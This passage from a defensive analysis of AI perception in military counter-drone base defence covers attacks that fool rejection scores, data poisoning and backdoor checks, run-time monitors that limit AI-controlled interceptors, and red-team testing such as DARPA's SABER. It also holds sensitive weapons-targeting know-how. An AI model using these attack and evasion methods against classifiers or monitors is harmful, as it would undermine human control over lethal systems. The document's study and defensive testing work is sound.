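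Rejection can work much better in a controlled setting. *FARE* (2025) used short-range radar to recognise faces and scored 96.91% on unknown people by the same measure. Liu, Meer and colleagues tested their distance rule on real radio signals from 18 known and six unknown drone types, and report that it rejected the unknown ones. All the drone signals came from one dataset, so results could differ at a new site.

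Similar classes remain difficult in other kinds of image. *RankOOD* (2025) reports that, in tests on small photographs, the highest-probability score had an average false-positive rate of 48% when the unknown classes resembled the known ones and 32% when they were very different. In thermal infrared images with buildings, a detector sometimes mistook aircraft for drones, according to *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026). The detector also found far fewer of the smallest drones, and a rejection test would have nothing to examine when a drone is missed. Camouflage combines unfamiliar conditions with similar classes. In an image collection described by *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), camouflaged vehicles generally remain visible, but branches and nets hide the details that distinguish one tracked vehicle from another.

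A buyer should ask for results at a threshold that the developer fixed before the test. *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) sets its thresholds from training data and measures accuracy on known and unknown radar targets separately. Because most test images show known targets, a system that rejects almost nothing could still score well on a single combined figure.

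### Attacks on the rejection score

An adversary who alters an image to fool a classifier can also try to fool the rejection test. *HALO* (2025) covers attacks that make an unknown drone look familiar, which gets it past the test, and attacks that make familiar objects look unknown, which fills the officer's screen with alarms. An attack designed for probability scores also significantly weakened a distance score, so switching to a different score may not help much.

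Gursoy and Mansard compared their combined score with 15 others on ordinary photographs, using four image classifiers. They first used ten attacks that targeted only the classifier. CADRef, the best of the other methods on ordinary unfamiliar images, fell from an average AUROC of 87% to 59%. The combined score did best, but reached only 62% to 72%. To catch 95% of the attacked images, it would also have flagged 71% to 89% of normal ones.

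When the attacker also optimised against the combined score, between 86% and 99% of the attacked images were misclassified and undetected. Many also evaded several of the simpler scores, which the attacker had not targeted. Scores run on the same classifier therefore share a common cause of failure.

These attacks changed an image's pixels directly. As with RAND's printed patterns, an outsider would find it much harder to produce the same effect in front of a real camera, but an intruder in the post's network would not.

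### Why most alarms are false

Even a good rejection test produces mostly false alarms when hostile inputs are rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is hostile, and a test catches 95% of hostile inputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 hostile ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 999} \approx 9\%.$$

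During a raid in which 1 input in 10 is hostile, 91% of the same test's alarms would be correct. The officer therefore needs to know the current threat level to judge how likely an alarm is to be correct. The example also overstates the test's performance, because a rejection score detects unfamiliar objects rather than hostile ones. The test may flag a child's kite and miss a common quadcopter carrying a bomb.

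If each of the seven posts assesses 2,000 objects a day, together they produce about 153 alarms a day. Checking these at five minutes each takes nearly 13 hours, more than one person's shift. The posts should score each track once, or at long intervals, because scoring every video frame would multiply the alarms.

A stricter threshold gives staff fewer alarms to check but misses more hostile inputs. If it catches 80% of hostile inputs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, 44% of alarms are correct, but the test misses 20 of every 100 hostile inputs instead of five. Developers should therefore choose the threshold based on how many alarms staff can handle and how much harm a miss would cause. *EchoHawk* (2026), a study of drone detection by sound, reports detection rates at fixed false-alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10% because working counter-drone systems tolerate few false alarms.

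A graded response can use a sensitive first test without sending every alarm to a person. A moderately high score could prompt the camera to take a closer look or the radar to vary its pulses. Suppose this second check confirms the alarm for 90% of hostile inputs and 2% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the first test's. Of the 1,094 alarms, it would confirm about 86 caused by hostile inputs and 20 caused by harmless ones, so 81% of the confirmed alarms would be correct. The seven posts would have about 15 confirmed alarms a day, or 74 minutes of work.

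The second check would also fail to confirm nine or ten of the hostile inputs the first test had caught. Software should therefore rank unconfirmed alarms lower rather than delete them. Alarms with very high scores, and unknown objects heading for the base, should go straight to a person. The rules of authorisation govern what the post may do about an object it cannot identify.

The test for unfamiliar inputs should run before a detection can start a track. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) describes a thermal infrared tracker that measured uncertainty only after a track had begun, so false detections could start tracks unchecked.

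### Keeping rejected inputs for review

The post should save the original image or signal for every rejection, along with its time, the readings from other sensors, the score, the threshold and the model version. An analyst needs the original data to rerun the case on a corrected model. The post should also save a random sample of accepted inputs, because unknown objects that the test missed appear only among the accepted inputs.

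Grouping similar rejected signals saves reviewers from examining the same new drone repeatedly. Liu, Meer and colleagues store rejected signals until there are enough to sort into groups. Their software split one drone type between two groups, probably because its signals differed when it was hovering, recording or navigating. A person should therefore check the groups before naming a new type.

Their system then trains the classifier on the new groups. At a military post, rejected inputs should first go through the same quarantine as other field data, because an enemy may have staged them. Reviewers should record what each object turned out to be, or that nobody could tell. After a few months, these records will show how many alarms were right at that site, giving developers a better basis for the threshold than an assumed rate of 1 in 1,000.

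## Separating perception from the authorisation to act

A track that reaches the officer at the base-defence post may carry a confidence score, a trust score for the post that sent it and a note on whether the classifier recognised the object. These details describe what is probably there. Whether anyone may shoot at the object is a separate decision. The perception system may report and recommend, but it should have no means of authorising fire.

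Every defence described so far lets some false tracks through. If the software that accepts a false track can also release a weapon, one successful deception is enough to cause a wrongful engagement. Separating the two functions forces the adversary to get past a second set of checks. It can stop an intruder in the perception software from firing the weapon, but the intruder can still give false information to the person who decides whether to fire.

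### Separate computers and keys

At the post, perception should run on one computer and authorisation on another, with its own power supply, clock and start-up checks. Two programs on one machine give weaker protection, because an intruder who takes over the operating system controls both.

The weapon should accept only orders signed with a key held only by the authorisation computer. An intruder who controls the perception computer can still create a false drone track, but any firing order they write will fail the weapon's signature check. Each order should name one track and one action, and expire after a few seconds so that nobody can record it and reuse it later.

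Perception should reach the authorisation computer only through a short message of fixed length. For each track, the message gives:

- position and velocity, with their uncertainties
- the time of the last measurement, with its uncertainty
- the sensors and posts that observed the object
- the sender's trust score and the classifier's rejection score
- the version of the software that produced the track

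The message cannot contain free text or attached files, because a complicated format gives an intruder more chances to exploit a flaw in the program that reads it.

A compromised perception computer could falsify these fields and report that three sensors agree when they do not. The authorisation computer therefore needs evidence that the perception computer cannot forge. If the radar and the camera each have a separate detector that signs its own detections, the authorisation computer can count valid signatures instead of relying on a number in the message. It can assess the quality of a timestamp against its own clock, and use attestation to verify whether the perception computer passed its start-up checks.

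A small program, the rule checker, then compares the evidence with a table of permitted actions. Five yes-or-no conditions give 2⁵ = 32 possible states of the evidence, so with four possible actions the developers can test all 128 combinations of state and action in an afternoon. They could not test a classifier this way, because the number of possible 1,920 by 1,080 pixel colour images has about 15 million digits.

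If a message arrives late or a field is empty, the checker should also treat the condition as failed and refuse to release the weapon. Missing evidence should not block warnings, so the officer should still see a track even if its camera report is missing.

### Run-time assurance

In a related method called run-time assurance, a complex component that nobody can fully verify controls the system, while a simple monitor checks the component's behaviour against a limit. If the component is about to cross the limit, the monitor switches control to a simple fallback. Developers have to verify the monitor, the fallback and the switching mechanism, but not the complex component.

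For example, a neural network might steer an interceptor drone that must stay inside a permitted zone. At speed $v$, with a reaction time $t_r$, a braking rate $a$ and a possible position error $e$, the monitor has to take over no closer to the boundary than

$$d = v t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} + e.$$

An interceptor travelling at 30 metres per second needs a margin of 155 metres before the boundary if it takes half a second to react, brakes at 5 metres per second squared and has a position error of up to 50 metres. It covers 15 metres while reacting and 90 while braking, and the position error adds the other 50. The monitor repeats this calculation many times a second, and the calculation does not depend on how the network steers. If a false satellite signal shifts the interceptor's estimated position by 300 metres, the monitor will enforce the boundary in the wrong place, so it should have a navigation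 source that the network does not use.

Run-time assurance works well for limits that engineers can write as a formula, such as where an interceptor may fly and for how long. They have no comparable formula for distinguishing a hostile drone from a friendly one. The run-time monitor can therefore limit the damage a false track causes, but it cannot detect that the track is false.

American and British policy both call for limits of this kind. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires measures that constrain an AI system's behaviour, which may include limits on place, time or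 function.

### Rules for the base-defence post

The table below gives one possible set of rules for the post. "Engagement" includes jamming as well as shooting, because a jammer can also cut off friendly radios, as happened in the exercise that Watling and Bronk observed. A recallable interceptor is a drone that can approach the object and look at it but needs a further order to strike.

| State of the evidence | Software may do by itself | Officer may order | What lifts the limit |
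|---|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of sensor agree and all checks pass | Alert the officer, point sensors | Interceptor launch, engagement | No limit applies |
| Only one kind of sensor reports the object | Alert, point other sensors | Launch of a recallable interceptor | A second kind of sensor, or a sentry's sighting |
| Poor time quality | Alert, search a wider area | Interceptor launch; engagement only if the weapon's own sensor is following the object | Agreement with a second time reference |
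| Distrusted sender | Alert, point the post's own sensors | Launch of a recallable interceptor | An observation by this post or a trusted one |
| Classifier rejects the input as unknown | Alert, save the data, point sensors | Launch of a recallable interceptor | The officer identifies the object from its image or behaviour |
| Start-up check failed | Report the failure; the checker ignores this computer's tracks | Manual defence, using sentries, optical sights and other posts | A restart that passes the check |

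When several rows apply, the checker permits only what all of them allow. The rules of engagement and the law may forbid an action that the table permits.

Suppose post 4 reports a quadcopter 2,300 metres from post 1 and closing at 20 metres per second, which gives post 1 at most 115 seconds to respond. Post 4's trust score is low and only its radar has detected the object, so two rows apply. The software alerts the officer and turns post 1's sensors towards the reported position. The officer sends people to shelter, but the checker would refuse an order to engage.

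At 15 seconds, post 1's own radar detects an object 2,000 metres away. The track no longer depends on post 4, but still only one kind of sensor supports it. At 65 seconds, the object is 1,000 metres away, and the infrared camera finds a warm object of the right size. The checker now lets the officer order an engagement. The officer has 50 seconds, minus the weapon's flight time, to do so.

In fog, the camera might find nothing. The officer could then launch the interceptor as soon as post 1's radar detects the object. At 30 metres per second, the interceptor would meet the drone 40 seconds later, 1,200 metres from the post, and its own camera could supply the missing observation at close range. If the sky there is empty, the false track will have led to one flight and a few minutes in a shelter.

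The officer also needs a way to tell the checker about evidence from outside the system, such as a sentry's sighting of the drone. A switch wired directly to the authorisation computer would let the officer do this without going through the perception system. The computer should record who used the switch and why.

### Whether a human decision is enough

Many systems rely on a person to approve each engagement. Whether this separates perception from the authorisation to act depends on what the person can see. Like a sensor's report, an approval is evidence that a track is real only if the person is more likely to approve real tracks than false ones.

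If the officer sees only the fused picture, and a false track looks exactly like a real one, he will approve both equally often, so his approval adds no evidence that a track is real. Now suppose he can also watch the camera's unprocessed video, and approves 95% of real tracks but only 20% of false ones. If half of the tracks he considers are real, 83% of those he approves will be real.

Where AI advises an operator, British Ministry of Defence policy recommends identifying other sources of information and their provenance, to show how much the AI influences the decision. At the post, these sources might be the raw video and a telephone line to the sentries. But they are of little use to an officer who has ten seconds to decide and can do hardly anything except accept or reject the label on the screen.

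On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two American F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, an incident the US Navy has since investigated in detail. The first missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The ship's crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group then attacking the ships, although nobody had spoofed a sensor.

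Two systems should have shown that the jets were friendly. Link 16, the data link through which the ships and aircraft share positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the second system, which identifies friendly aircraft by coded challenges and replies, had failed intermittently for weeks, sometimes showing old data, and that the people on watch did not know it was not working. They also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed.

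An unanswered challenge is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile when the equipment may not be working. Suppose that nine in ten aircraft approaching the carrier are friendly, that friendly aircraft answer 98% of challenges when the equipment works, and that hostile ones never answer. Silence then lowers the chance that an aircraft is friendly from 90% to 15% if the equipment always works, but only to 82% if it is out of order half the time.

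Investigators partly blamed over-reliance on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). They mainly blamed the commanding officer, whose decision they called "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information available to the crew. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, too little challenge from others on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group. It leaves out the equipment faults, although a Navy officer told reporters the identification problem affected other ships too. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the ships' combat system.

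In this case, better information existed, but it did not change the captain's decision in time. Even after someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, the strike group's watch captain gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes, Air Force Times reports. Independent evidence helps only if the person deciding sees it next to the track. The post's display should show "identification system not working" beside any object that has failed to answer. Any post should also be able to send a signed hold-fire message straight to the authorisation computers.

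Misidentification has killed people before. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. An adversary who could deliberately cause the same kind of misidentification could bring about a similar shootdown without access to the weapon.

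### When an enemy triggers the safeguards

Rules like those in the table give an adversary an easy new way to switch off the defence. He can jam satellite navigation, fly strange-looking kites or make the posts treat one another's reports as unreliable until the checker restricts engagement, and then send the real drones.

American policy rules out the simplest form of caution. The Department of Defense counts spoofing and decoys among the causes of weapon failure, but adds that minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets". Commanders have to weigh the harm from a wrongful action against the harm from failing to act. If a wrongful action costs $C_w$ and failing to respond to a real attack costs $C_f$, acting has the lower expected cost when the probability $p$ of a real attack satisfies

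$$p > \frac{C_w}{C_w + C_f}.$$

The costs below are invented. They assume that each response would prevent an attack that otherwise costs 50 units.

| Response | Cost if there is no attack | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound the alarm and send people to shelter | 1 | 2% |
| Launch a recallable interceptor | 5 | 9% |
| Fire at something that may be a crewed aircraft | 5,000 | 99% |

In the earlier example of a radar track with no heat source and no radio signal, the chance that the track was a real drone was 19% on a clear night and 69% in fog. If every real drone there were hostile, the post would be justified in sounding the alarm and using the interceptor at either probability, but not in firing at what might be a crewed aircraft. Missing evidence should therefore change which response the post chooses, but it seldom rules out every response.

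Probability alone is a poor rule for firing, however, because an adversary who fakes a convincing attack also raises $p$ and can push it past any threshold. Before taking an irreversible action, the post should also require confirmation from a second kind of sensor or a sighting by the sentry. Some real drones will not meet this condition. At the detection rates in the earlier comparison of sensors, only 68% of small drones would register on two of the three sensors, and the post would have to rely on interceptors and shelters for the rest.

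A degraded mode is a reduced set of permitted functions that a system uses when it cannot trust some of its evidence. Several design choices make these modes less useful to an attacker.

When some of its evidence fails, a post should give up only the functions that depend on that evidence. A post that has lost satellite time, for example, stops locating transmitters but can keep pairing radar returns with images. A failed start-up check at one post should not restrict what the other six may do with their own tracks.

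The defence should become more alert when it enters a degraded mode. Jamming that begins just as an unknown object appears is evidence of an attack, so the post should call in more people, turn sensors towards the gap in coverage and launch interceptors earlier. Frequent false alarms will still wear people down, and an adversary can keep a base's personnel awake by causing 30 alarms a night without sending any armed drones.

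Returning to normal operation needs as much care as leaving it. If the post waits five minutes after each burst of jamming before trusting a receiver again, an enemy can keep it degraded all night with a one-second burst every five minutes, or 12 seconds of transmission an hour. If the post returns to normal as soon as the jamming stops, its mode may change every few seconds. A better rule is to return as soon as the evidence passes a fresh test, such as agreement between the receiver and the local clock, and to wait only when no test is possible.

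Finally, no degraded mode should give software more authority than it has in normal operation. Otherwise the adversary will try to trigger that mode. The developers can check every case. With five conditions, there are 80 pairs of states in which one condition changes from passed to failed and the others stay the same. In all 80, the failure should not add any action that software may take without a person.

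These measures reduce the attacker's advantage without removing it. If the enemy jams every post, fog blinds the cameras and 20 drones arrive together, the officer will have to accept a higher risk of either a wrongful engagement or a hit on the base. Commanders should decide beforehand which risk they prefer, and for which parts of the base, since nobody will have time to debate it during the raid. The British Ministry of Defence wants users to train for such cases by practising situations that force them back to older ways of working.

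### American and British policy

Directive 3000.09 dates from 2012, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) gives January 2023 as its latest update. The directive requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on the system's status, and design that resists interference by unauthorised parties. It does not prescribe separate computers, separate keys or a rule checker.

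Under the directive, the post's classification depends on who selects the target. The system is semi-autonomous as long as the officer selects each drone before the weapon engages it, even if software finds, tracks and identifies the drones and recommends an order of priority. If the base added a mode in which the weapon selects and engages drones while the officer watches and can intervene, the system would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

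Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. Neither version of the post would need this approval, because the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons and also supervised autonomous weapons that defend an occupied base against urgent or massed attacks by engaging equipment rather than people. Testing and legal review still apply. The exemption for supervised weapons makes sense when attacks come too fast for someone to approve each engagement, but a supervisor also has the least time to notice a false track during those attacks.

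On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no updated directive appears to have been published by early October.

CSIS wants the update to cover any software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that commands other weapons. The present directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, and CSIS argues that people still apply its definition mainly to the drone or missile that delivers the force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tighter definitions over a complete rewrite. The wider reading has a practical advantage for a network like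 that of the seven posts, because a change to the shared perception software can alter what every connected weapon engages, even if the weapons themselves are unchanged.

Other recent decisions point towards more autonomy. US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026 without public announcement, describes a possible future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In the same report, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing present practice, so both statements can be true.

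The Pentagon is also speeding up approval of counter-drone equipment. Under a memorandum reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must treat delay as an operational risk. The armed services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The memorandum does not change the rules for using these weapons. Its effect on the post would depend on whether officials count a retrained classifier or an edited rule table as a material change. They should, because either can change what the post shoots at.

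According to a 2025 Ministry of Defence report, Britain's principal framework for military AI was still the 2024 policy JSP 936. The policy is based on "meaningful human control", exercised through human involvement suited to the situation. Developers must analyse which functions belong to people and which to machines, and ensure that people remain accountable for the effects. According to its cover note, the policy is in many ways an ideal end state, because many of the supporting tools are still in development.

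If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, the British Ministry of Defence requires users to take it out of service until someone at the appropriate level has reviewed it. This is sensible for a faulty classifier, but an adversary who can provoke such behaviour could use the rule to remove a working defence for days. The post's staff would need an approved degraded mode to fall back on and a reviewer they can reach at night.

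## Testing the whole system under attack

Every safeguard at the base-defence post can pass its own test and the post can still fail, for example if an adversary deliberately triggers the safeguards just before a raid. Nathaniel Bastian, the US Army officer who manages DARPA's SABER programme, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that people have concentrated too much on the model, when an enemy can also attack the surroundings, the sensors, the data pipeline and the links between them.

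### Harmful outcomes and how to measure them

Before any test, the developers should write down which outcomes count as harm. For the post, these might be firing at a friendly or harmless aircraft, giving no alert before a hostile drone comes within 500 metres, and losing the ability to engage for more than five minutes. If they write the list afterwards, they will be tempted to leave out whatever went wrong. They then need six measures.

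| Measure | How to calculate it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of harmful outcomes | Trials that end in a listed harm, divided by all trials of that attack | Averaging over many attacks, which hides one that nearly always works |
| False tracks confirmed | Confirmed tracks with no real object behind them, per attack | Ignoring how long each one lasts |
| Time to detection | From the first false signal to the first alarm about it | Leaving out attacks that nobody detected |
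| Time to recovery | From that alarm until the picture is correct and all functions are back | Stopping the clock when the alarm clears |
| Real targets wrongly rejected | Real drones that the system discards or never confirms, divided by all real drones flown | Measuring this only when there is no attack |
| Availability | The share of time in which the post can perform all its functions | Counting a degraded mode as normal operation |

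Suppose staff notice 12 of 20 attacks after an average of five seconds and never notice the other eight. Reporting the time to detection as five seconds would be misleading. False alarms can also reduce availability when there is no attack. If 12 false alarms a day each put the post into a degraded mode for ten minutes, it loses two hours a day, and its availability is 92%.

Suppliers often quote a detector's accuracy instead, but accuracy is a poor measure of harm. If 1% of the inputs in a test are hostile, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99% accurate. A detector that catches 95% of false echoes is no help if its alarm comes after 40 seconds and the officer must decide within 30. One that catches only 70% may be good enough if the camera and the rule checker stop the rest.

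The developers also cannot work out the rate of harm by multiplying the results of separate tests, because a single cause can make several layers fail at once. They have to run attacks through the whole system, including the officer.

### What the attackers know

Testers usually describe an attacker's access by how much of the model the attacker can see. A white-box attacker can see everything, including the weights. A gray-box attacker knows only part of the model, such as its design but not its weights. A black-box attacker can only supply inputs and observe outputs. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds a "hidden-box" level, apparently for attackers who cannot even query the model.

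Attackers of the post differ in their access as well as in their knowledge of the model. The developers should test the system against at least an outsider with a transmitter, an outsider who also has a copy of the classifier, an insider with post 4's keys, and a supplier who can change training images. It makes sense to start with the strongest attacker, because if he fails, weaker versions of the same attack need less testing. If he succeeds where a weaker one fails, the post's safety depends on a secret that the enemy may learn as soon as he captures a post.

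Two public catalogues help testers avoid overlooking a type of attack. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities and by the stage of learning they affect. ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, lists the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Both focus on AI, so testers have to add delayed time messages, false radar echoes and fabricated tracks sent by a post.

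### Layers alone, combined and removed

To test a single layer, testers should apply the attack directly to it. For example, to see how post 1 handles a false track from a neighbouring post, they should send one using post 4's real key rather than first trying to break into post 4. They can also change one alert threshold to see whether the software still loads, or delay time messages by 100 microseconds to see when the alarm sounds.

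The next tests should combine attacks. The nine attacks listed earlier for the post form 36 pairs and 84 groups of three. Testing every pair 60 times would take 2,160 trials, or 180 hours at five minutes each, but most of these can run in simulation. Live trials should start with pairs in which one attack removes the evidence that would expose the other, such as jamming the radio receiver while creating a false radar echo.

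The developers should then switch off one layer at a time and repeat the attacks. The invented results below show why they should also switch off some layers together.

| Version of the system | Harmful outcomes in 200 attacks | Real drones rejected in 200 ordinary flights |
|---|---|---|
| All layers on | 4 | 18 |
| No limits on other posts' tracks | 17 | 17 |
| No comparison of sensors | 31 | 8 |
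| No rejection of unfamiliar inputs | 5 | 9 |
| Neither comparison nor rejection | 58 | 3 |

The rejection test stops many attacks that the comparison of sensors would otherwise have to stop. Removing only the test (fourth row) adds just one harmful outcome, which could be chance, and halves the number of real drones the system rejects. But when the comparison is off too, harmful outcomes rise from 31 to 58. The test would therefore matter in fog, when the camera provides nothing to compare. The developers might reasonably keep it and relax its threshold in clear weather.

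### Field trials with testers who know the defences

An attack that works in the laboratory may fail outdoors, as RAND's printed patterns did at a distance. DARPA's call for proposals *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) treats laboratory results as an upper bound on an attack's effect and leaves open whether attacks reach it in practice. Field trials can also correct overestimates of a defence, because glare or dust may weaken one that worked indoors.

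A fixed set of known attacks is useful for checking that an update has not broken anything, but it is weak evidence of security. The developers can adjust the system until it stops every attack in the set, while a real adversary will look for one outside it. Suppose a randomly chosen new variation has a 2% chance of getting through. An adversary who tries 100 independent variations on a copy of the system has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one that works. He can then use only that one against the base, where it may work nearly every time rather than 2% of the time.

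NIST likewise concludes that security benchmarks for AI systems in general need to keep changing, because attackers tailor their methods to particular targets and defences. It recommends competitions in which people attack real models and defences. The post's testers should similarly receive the design documents, the thresholds and enough time to change their attacks after each failure.

The officer and staff, by contrast, should not know which trials contain an attack. If they know any track in an exercise might be false, they will reject more false tracks than they would on normal duty, and probably more real ones. Testers should therefore mix attacks with ordinary flights. They should also keep live weapons disconnected throughout.

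*Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, Bastian's (2025) slides for prospective bidders, sets out six phases of cybersecurity testing based on the Pentagon's 2020 guidebook. Testers start by understanding the requirements and the points of attack, then take part in a cooperative search for weaknesses, and finally assess the system while acting as the enemy. According to the slides, the Pentagon had no equivalent for AI in March 2025. The same order is sensible for the post, because testers who begin as adversaries may take a week to find a weakness that its own engineers could have pointed out in an hour.

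### What 60 failed attacks prove

If an attack succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that it fails in all of $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest success rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence makes that chance equal to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 60 trials this gives 4.9%. An attack that works 4.9% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

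| Trials without a success | Highest success rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one of the 60 attacks succeeds, the limit rises to 7.7%. Fixing the flaw changes the system, so the testers need 60 new trials to get back to 4.9% and cannot just delete the successful attack from the old results.

The trials also have to be independent, and field trials rarely are. Sixty flights, flown ten a day for six days, share six sets of weather, light and equipment settings. If results from the same day have a correlation of 0.5, the 60 flights provide about as much information as 60/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or 11, independent flights, and the limit is roughly 24%. Spreading the 60 flights over more days would provide much more information, though it would cost more.

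The limit applies only to the attack and system version that the testers used. For example, sixty failed attempts with a false radar echo provide no evidence about poisoned training data.

### DARPA's SABER programme

SABER is the most direct public attempt to do this kind of testing on military AI. Its purpose is to build a red team, a group that acts as the enemy to find weaknesses, along with the tools and procedures it needs. DARPA has asked for proposals on ways to combine physical objects, attacks on models, computer intrusion and electronic warfare. It will share its findings with the teams whose vehicles it attacks, but the programme does not include improving their defences.

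The plan has two exercises, each lasting nine months.

| | Ground exercise | Air exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System under attack | A self-driving off-road vehicle | Rotary-wing drones |
| Sensors | Visible light, thermal, GPS, LiDAR, radar | Visible light, probably thermal |
| What the red team tries to reduce | Average speed on the way to a goal | Success rate of missions such as reconnaissance or strike |
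| Programme months | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |

Each exercise has four experiments, each lasting at least seven days, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. The first experiment uses only existing tools and sets the baseline. When a prospective bidder asked whether defeating one sensor would be enough, DARPA replied that the red team would need to consider effects on several. The ground exercise is therefore especially relevant to systems that rely on sensor fusion.

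Under the call for proposals, the attackers start without passwords, planted backdoors or advance copies of the model's weights. In later answers to bidders, DARPA is more flexible and promises experiments at every access level from white-box to hidden-box. The red team may break into a computer to change a model's weights and so alter the steering, but may not take over the steering directly, because that would test ordinary cybersecurity. DARPA also plans to examine how hard the attacks are to notice and to test poisoned data pipelines, though it does not guarantee that the other side will train on the poisoned data.

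The programme's score rewards attacks that do damage quickly and cheaply:

$$\text{ARTE} = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}.$$

$P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of preparing and delivering the attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights $\theta$ add up to 1. DARPA wants the score to be 40% above the baseline by the last experiment of each exercise.

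Suppose the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost. A baseline attack that cuts the vehicle's speed to 60% of normal, with $T$ and $C$ both at 0.5, scores 1/0.55 = 1.82. The score rises to 2.5 if the attack cuts the speed to 30%, or if it leaves the speed at 60% but lowers $T$ and $C$ to 0.2. Both changes matter to a defender, since enemies are more likely to use a cheap attack, but a buyer should ask for $P$ separately because the score doesn't distinguish between them.

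At least three companies have joined. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports contracts of $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin and $3.9 million for BAE Systems. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

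SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026), which reproduces the official notice, dates BAE's award to 1 February 2026. If the schedule started on that date, the ground exercise would have begun around June 2026 and the air exercise would follow in March 2027. Kitware's later announcement suggests the dates may have moved. No results from either exercise appear to be public as of early October 2026. Many may never be released, because some of the work is classified and DARPA must approve every publication in advance.

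Even complete results would leave gaps for the base-defence post. SABER measures lost speed and failed missions, not wrongful engagements, and DARPA told bidders to assume that the vehicles operate independently. The planned exercises are therefore unlikely to show what happens when one of seven posts sends false data to the others.

### Evidence to ask for before accepting a system

A buyer who asks whether a system has a safeguard will usually hear that it does. The questions below ask for a result instead.

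| Claimed feature | Evidence to request |
|---|---|
| Detects spoofing | Harmful outcomes for each attack, with the number of trials, the days they covered and the 95% limit |
| Fuses several sensors | Results with each sensor deceived alone, and with each pair deceived together |
| Uses vetted training data | The source records, the size of the sample that inspectors checked, and how many deliberately planted backdoors the tests found |
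| Verifies signed software | Logs of the system refusing a changed threshold, an old version and a file signed with a leaked key |
| Protects its clock | The largest clock error that delayed messages caused, and the time until the alarm |
| Resists compromised nodes | Results against a node with valid keys, including how often the system flagged honest nodes |
| Rejects unknown objects | Results on drone types that the developers never saw, at a threshold fixed beforehand |
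| Has a degraded mode | How long attackers kept the system in it, and how many real drones got through meanwhile |
| Keeps a human in control | The share of false and real tracks that officers approved without knowing which were which |
| Has faced a red team | Who the testers were, what they knew, and every attack that worked, including those since fixed |

The buyer should be suspicious of a red-team report that lists no successful attacks. The system may be excellent, but the testers may instead have had too little time or access to find its weaknesses.

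Acceptance applies only to the version tested and the setting it was tested in. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says that SABER's exercises should be more than one-off checks, and the post needs repeated testing too. If the testers save the data from every attack, staff can replay it through a new version within hours.

| Event | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Backdoor tests, then all saved attacks and ordinary flights |
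| Changed alert threshold or rule table | All saved attacks and ordinary flights |
| New, moved or repaired sensor | Calibration, then live trials of the sensor comparison |
| New post in the network, or new keys after a capture | Live trials with one post sending false tracks |
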